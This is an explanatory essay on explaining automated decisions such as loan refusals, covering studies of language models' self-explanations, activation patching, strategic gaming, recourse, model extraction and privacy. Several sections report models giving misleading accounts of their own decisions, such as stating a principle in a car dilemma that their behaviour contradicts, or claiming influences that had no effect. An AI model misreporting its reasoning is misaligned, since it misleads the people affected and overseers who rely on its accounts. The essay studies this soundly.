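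In another case, the reasoning left out the cause of the model's decision but didn't give a false one. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model made him a peacemaker in 29 of 30 attempts. In 27 of the 30, the reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When the request used a fictional name instead, the model wrote a peacemaker in only 3 of 30 attempts, so its knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the original request.

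### Normalized simulatability gain

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint gives researchers nothing to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Their measure is:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

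The numerator is the ordinary simulatability gain, and the denominator is the largest gain any explanation could have produced. If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the result is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanation corrected 30% of their errors on balance. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but it gives 0.90. A negative result means the explanation misled observers more than it helped them.

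Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whether a car should swerve. They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each dataset, 7,000 in all. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which they handled separately. Both cases came from the real data, which avoids the impossible combinations of features that can arise when a program alters records at random.

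Each model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation.

On average, the explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain was 11.0% to 36.5%, so even the best model's explanations left almost two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. The average gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on the diabetes data, and for some combinations of model and dataset the gain was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

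Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by asking each question many times. Someone who always predicted the most likely answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models listed. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it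 chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in this dilemma.

The misleading explanations don't generally look like attempts to hide bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the factors most relevant to the task. But they studied models with no clear incentive to misreport, so the results may not apply to models that have one.

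### Whether models know something special about themselves

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model, which had given the same answer but had no information about how the original model reached it. The table shows the normalized gain from each kind of explanation for the three strongest models in each family.

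| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the differences were too consistent to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves. But the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so an outsider who saw only the case and the answer could have worked out most of what the predictors learned.

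The rest may not require a model to inspect its own computation. A model that gives age a lot of weight may write about age whenever it discusses a patient, including when it explains another model's answer. Its explanations would then fit its own behaviour best because the same tendency produced both.

### What people and other models learn from the explanations

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, and people may benefit much less from the explanations. Hong and Roth (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 2026) tested both people and language models. They took yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge and changed each one in several ways, for example by replacing "all" with "some". The predictors saw a model's answer to the original question and had to predict its answer to the altered one.

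The explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. But the accuracy of 28 people who read GPT-4's explanations rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth describe a participant whose correct prediction of a model's answer became wrong because of a persuasive detail in an explanation. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. A fluent letter might similarly leave a refused applicant much more confident about how the lender's model decides, but hardly better at predicting its decisions. Hong and Roth also found that a language model was a poor substitute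 for human subjects, since its predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from a program that altered parts of the passage and recorded how the answer changed. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

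| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

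Quoting the right sentence verbatim was far more useful than smoothly rewriting the evidence, so a lender that uses a language model to rewrite its attribution scores in polished prose may be removing what makes them useful.

Reasoning written before the answer did best, but much of its benefit again wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. One model's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of other models' answers. The ranking also depends on the task. In the January study, explanations written after the answer were slightly more helpful than reasoning written before it. A lender that asked "why?" after a decision would get the kind of explanation that did poorly in the June study.

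### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly, developers could train them to do better, but they would need examples of correct explanations. Karvonen and colleagues built a program to produce these examples. It runs a model 30 times on each of many real prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

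In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of computer code, a model misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of such results. First they asked the models whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training substantially improved the answers, including on prompts from a different source. It brought them close to the answers of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had read the same conversations.

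But this ability didn't seem to come from self-knowledge, because another model trained on the same evidence about the first model's behaviour predicted that behaviour just as well. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' conclusion and with an earlier study that used planted hints and found privileged access in the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it might appear with more training data.

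Explanations that models write in their own words are closer to what an applicant needs, but training models to write them gave mixed results. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After training, they helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, which did better with the conversation alone. Training had made the explanations confident and specific, but they were often wrong.

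The smaller model also learned to report an influence whether or not there had been one. The researchers asked it about moral judgements in which the user had suggested an answer. Before training, it cited the suggestion as a reason in about 1% of cases, whether or not the suggestion had mattered. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer and 82% of those where it had made little or no difference. The larger model learned to distinguish the two somewhat better, with rates of 61% and 31%. A lender's model that behaved like the smaller one might tell most refused applicants that their address had counted against them, even when it had not.

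The prompts in this study were much messier than the tidy records Mayne and colleagues used, which may be why the results were worse. A job application falls in between, since it contains free text but leads to a yes-or-no decision.

### Changing a model's internal activations

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can test causes directly. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists in a series of layers before it answers. To find out how a mention of disability led to a rejection, a researcher could:

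1. write two versions of a job application that differ only in whether they mention the disability, and confirm that the model rejects one and accepts the other;
2. run both versions and save the activations;
3. rerun the rejected version, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with those from the accepted version;
4. see whether the decision changes, then repeat the test at other places.

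In activation patching, a researcher copies some of a model's intermediate values from one run into another. If this turns a rejection into an acceptance, the copied values carried the information that made the difference. In a related method, steering, the researcher adds numbers that represent a concept and observes the effect. Both methods are interventions, because the researcher sets an intermediate value and lets the rest of the calculation run as usual.

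Merely reading a model's activations is less informative about causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations in words or list the concepts active in them, but none made it better at predicting which edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For one tool, they explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour. The study isn't evidence against patching and steering, which it left out because they come too close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

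Interventions have worked well on narrow questions. For example, when researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with one of California, the model gave the state capital as Sacramento instead of Austin.

Wang and colleagues measured how training a model to follow instructions and human norms changed the influence of sex, race and disability on hiring decisions at each layer. In one model, Olmo-3-32B, the training had almost no effect in the early layers, but by the last layer it had shifted the decision in favour of women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones. This helps to locate a general bias, but a particular candidate can't use it to find out whether she was rejected because of her disability.

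Several problems make it hard to turn the results of such tests into a usable reason for an applicant. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't see or change its activations, so the developer would have to run the test. The result also describes only a set of numbers at some layer, and somebody has to establish which concept they represent. If the model stores the same information in two places, replacing one copy may have no effect even though the information mattered. The altered activations may also form a combination that never occurs in normal use, much as SHAP can create impossible applicants.

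For most of an applicant's questions, it is simpler to change the file and rerun the model than to intervene on the model's internal representations. Intervening is more promising when the suspected cause isn't a separate item in the file. Suppose a model infers from a two-year gap in someone's career that she has been ill. Deleting the gap would also change how much experience she appears to have. A researcher who had found the model's representation of illness could remove only that and see whether the decision changed.

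### Whether a model's own account is a valid explanation

The Dutch authority's draft guidance rejects self-explanations. According to PPC Land, the guidance cites a 2024 academic paper that found language models can't explain themselves. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest this is too sweeping, since the explanations did help other models predict behaviour.

The authority's conclusion still seems right for decisions about individuals. European law requires the explanation to be faithful. An explanation that is informative on average may be false in a particular applicant's case, and neither the applicant nor the lender could tell by reading it.

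*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* is more permissive. It argues that public authorities can, in some circumstances, use text from a language model to meet their duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, and it stresses human oversight. The two positions are compatible if an official makes the decision and adopts the text only after checking that it states her own reasons. If the model made the decision and the official merely signed the letter, the text would still be the model's explanation of its own decision.

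A lender could also treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it. Suppose the model approves the refused applicant's file in 3 of 30 runs, but in 27 of 30 when the lender changes her debt to 10. The lender can then tell her that her debt mattered. If the model approves the changed file in only 4 of 30 runs, the lender should look for another reason. If it approves the unchanged file in 12 of 30 runs, it refused her partly by chance, and the lender shouldn't be using it to decide. Such testing is affordable for important decisions, since Karvonen and colleagues' much longer investigations cost one or two dollars each.

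The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using the language model only to extract income, savings and debt from the applicant's documents, then applying the loan rule to those figures. The explanation would come from the rule, and the applicant could check the three figures herself.

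## Conflicting interests: gaming, secrecy and the choice of explanation

An applicant can change the figures a lender sees without making any lasting change to her finances. Suppose the refused applicant learns that savings of 10 thousand would have been enough. She borrows 5 thousand from a relative, shows the lender her bank balance that afternoon and returns the money the next morning. A bank loan would have appeared in her file as new debt, but the lender does not know about the relative. Her score rises from 15 to 20 and she gets the loan, although she is no more likely to repay it than before.

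Lenders have interests of their own. They decide which of several true explanations to send, and they may want to keep their models secret.

### Telling gaming from improvement

Research on strategic classification studies decision rules when the people they judge adapt to them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, assume that each person chooses the action a that maximises

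f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where x is her data, f(x + a) is what the resulting decision is worth to her, and c(a; x) is what the action costs her. Suppose the loan is worth 2 thousand to the applicant. Borrowing for a day costs her 0.1, and saving 5 thousand over two years means going without things worth 1.5. She gains 1.9 by borrowing and 0.5 by saving, so she borrows.

According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), the standard theory assumes that changing someone's data never changes the true outcome, so every adaptation counts as gaming. Miller and colleagues drop this assumption and compare the average true outcome before and after people adapt to a rule. They classify the rule as encouraging improvement if the average rises, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

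This comparison requires causal knowledge. Savings may help people keep up their payments when they lose a job, in which case saving more makes someone a better borrower. Or careful people may both save and repay, in which case saving only to please the lender doesn't make repayment more likely. The lender's records could look the same either way.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure. Suppose applicants could change only their savings. A rule could make them better borrowers only if savings affected repayment, so a method that always found such a rule, or reported that there was none, would also determine whether savings affect repayment.

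A lender doesn't necessarily have to drop every input that isn't a cause. In one of their examples, a rule uses only a symptom of the true outcome and still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. The lender could apply the same idea by asking for the average balance over a year. Few relatives would lend 5 thousand for that long, so more applicants would have to save.

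Gaming can also hurt honest applicants. Suppose 800 applicants have savings of 10 and 90% of them repay, while another 200 borrow the money for a day and only 60% of them repay. Overall, 84% of applicants who show savings of 10 repay. A lender that wants at least 85% would stop accepting savings of 10, even from the honest applicants. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that a model's overall accuracy declines as gaming spreads. Secrecy would make gaming harder, but it would also keep honest applicants from learning what to improve.

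### Advice that changes the true outcome

A lender can at least avoid recommending gaming. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(good outcome | do(a), the person's data) ≥ γ

For a loan, the good outcome is repayment, and γ is the required level of confidence, such as 95%. Ordinary causal recourse instead requires a high chance of approval. If debt causes defaults but savings are only a sign of carefulness, causal recourse might recommend that the applicant save 5 thousand, while improvement-focused recourse would recommend reducing her debt, even if that was harder.

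König and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data, so they knew the true causes. In one setting, an employer predicts programming skill from people's education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another, a hospital predicts whether visitors have Covid. The table shows the results for each method at a target confidence of 95%.

| Setting | Method | Good true outcome | Accepted by the original model | Accepted after a refit | Average cost |
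|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Causal recourse recommended that the programmers polish their GitHub profiles, which did not make them more skilled. The other method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which took about 100 times as much estimated effort. That ratio depends on the effort values the researchers chose, which were 5 for each extra unit of education or experience and 0.0001 for each extra update to the code on GitHub.

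In the Covid results, improvement-focused recourse required nearly four times as much effort from visitors and gave them a slightly lower chance of getting in, so a visitor who only wanted to get in would do better to hide her symptoms. Most of the benefit of her extra effort goes to the hospital's patients. A borrower has more to gain from improving, because a loan she can't repay may leave her worse off than a refusal.

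König and colleagues don't require approval separately, because an accurate model should detect the improvement. They prove that if the model approves everyone whose predicted chance of a good outcome is above t, the chance of approval is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t). With γ at 95% and t at 50%, that minimum is 90%. The guarantee depends on causal knowledge that lenders rarely have. Improvement-focused advice, like other advice about what to do next, can hide grounds for a complaint, so the researchers recommend showing people other explanations as well.

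Advice that helps people game a model can also stop working because people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers refit a model after many people have acted on the advice. In a setting based on college records, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance rates for improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any setting. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improving, so the difference would probably be smaller where gaming isn't easier.

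Advice to act on a real cause can still fail when the model is refitted. In a constructed example, an employer accepts everyone with both a degree and an active GitHub profile, because 55% of these people are qualified. It rejects people with neither and tells them to get a degree. They do, and their profiles become active too, but only about 18% of them end up qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, only 43% of people with a degree and an active profile are qualified, and the refitted model rejects everyone with both. If the advice had been required to give these particular people a 95% chance of improvement, the employer would not have told them to get a degree.

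### Choosing among true explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant challenging a refusal. They argue that post hoc explanations can't settle disputes of the second kind:

1. A lender that expects a challenge has no incentive to reveal how its system really works.
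2. A complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision, and different methods produce different plausible explanations.
3. So the lender can choose an explanation that suits it, and nobody can show that another one was correct.
4. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the system directly, and wouldn't need the explanation.

The second premise has good support. On German credit records with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also found that, for a typical person about whom boosted trees and logistic regression agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the boosted trees also worked for the logistic regression. A lender choosing between two similarly accurate models is therefore also choosing which explanations it can give people. Other researchers have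 shown that providers can skew explanations on purpose.

But the third step claims too much. The postcode lender's claim that debt caused its refusals is false, and changing the debt and rerunning the model would show this. The lender's real choice is which true statement to send. The loan applicant's main problem is her income, savings or debt, depending on the comparison, and if the letter names only her income, she has no reason to check the figure for her debt.

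A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. Applicants would then need to know that the lender had followed the instructions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic way to check this for LIME. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each explanation it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant's computer verify that the lender ran the agreed method on the committed model. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. One server could therefore need up to 104 days to produce proofs for 100,000 decisions. The proof also can't show that LIME was the right method, or that the lender had the correct figure for the applicant's debt.

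Audits are another possible check, but they need access to the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider applicants, or an organisation acting for them, who pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. They prove that this can take a very large number of cases, because a local explanation applies only to people similar to the applicant. If an explanation covers one applicant in 100,000, a pool of 10,000 applicants will usually contain nobody else it covers. An auditor who can rerun the model on cases they choose doesn't have this problem.

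Bordt and colleagues would have such an auditor ignore the explanations and test the system for discrimination. That makes sense for finding patterns across groups, but in a dispute over one applicant's case, a letter gives her and the auditor a specific claim to check. The fourth step therefore shows only that explanations aren't enough without access to the system.

Simulable models provide the most direct check. The loan applicant can calculate her score of 15 herself and try any comparison she likes, whatever reason the lender gives. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticisms not to apply to such models, though they knew of no research testing them in adversarial settings. The lender would keep some discretion, because many simple rules may be equally accurate. But it would have to choose a rule once, in a form everyone could see, rather than make a separate choice for each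 letter.

### What explanations reveal about a model

Courts can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret, but a lender may still reveal its model through the explanations it does send. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) that outsiders can use counterfactuals to build a faithful copy of a model with few queries. Researchers have since calculated how many queries this takes.

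When the rule is a weighted sum, a single letter with exact figures can reveal all of it. When the lender measured distance by squared changes, the nearest approved application changed the applicant's income, savings and debt by 1.67, 3.33 and −1.67. These changes are in the same proportions as the rule's weights, and applying the weights to the altered application gives the cut-off, 20.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any weighted sum if the distance is smooth. If the lender adds up absolute changes instead, a letter may contain only "savings of 10", which reveals much less. Someone who can choose which applications to ask about then needs up to one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or four for the loan rule. If the counterfactuals include a safety margin, she needs up to four counterfactuals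 and four ordinary decisions. Adding up absolute changes therefore protects the model better, as well as giving people short explanations. These results assume that the lender always gives the exact nearest change, so rounded figures would usually reveal less.

Outsiders can copy decision trees and random forests too. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes a method in which the outsider asks for the counterfactual nearest to the midpoint of the whole range of possible applications. The answer reveals a threshold. The outsider splits the range there and repeats the process in each part until no counterfactuals remain. The copy then makes the same decision as the original on every possible application. By the paper's worst-case formula, copying a tree with three inputs and four thresholds on each takes 249 queries, but a tree with ten such inputs takes about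 20 million. In the paper's experiments, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the only earlier one that guaranteed a perfect copy of a tree.

A refused applicant is in a much weaker position because she gets only one letter, about her own file. This method needs answers about invented applicants and lets the questioner restrict where each counterfactual may lie. The risk is greater for a company that answers unlimited queries online.

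### What explanations reveal about other people

Some methods explain a refusal by showing the applicant a similar person who was approved. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, warns that revealing real cases can breach privacy. A neighbour might recognise an unnamed person from their age, job and debts.

Lenders can blur the records, but this makes them less useful. In tests reported in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), publishing only profiles that belonged to a group of similar ones usually protected sensitive details better but greatly reduced the number of valid counterfactuals. The applicant may also risk her own privacy if she has to submit her details to find a match. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets her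 retrieve the nearest approved case without revealing her data to the lender, though she can still see the other person's record.

Describing an altered version of the applicant's own file avoids showing anyone else's, but it can still reveal something about past customers. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) found that a single piece of recourse advice can help an outsider infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For a lender's model, that could reveal that the person had once borrowed from it. The risk was greatest for models with many inputs that overfitted their training data. A rule with three weights, fitted to thousands of borrowers, should reveal very little about any one of them.
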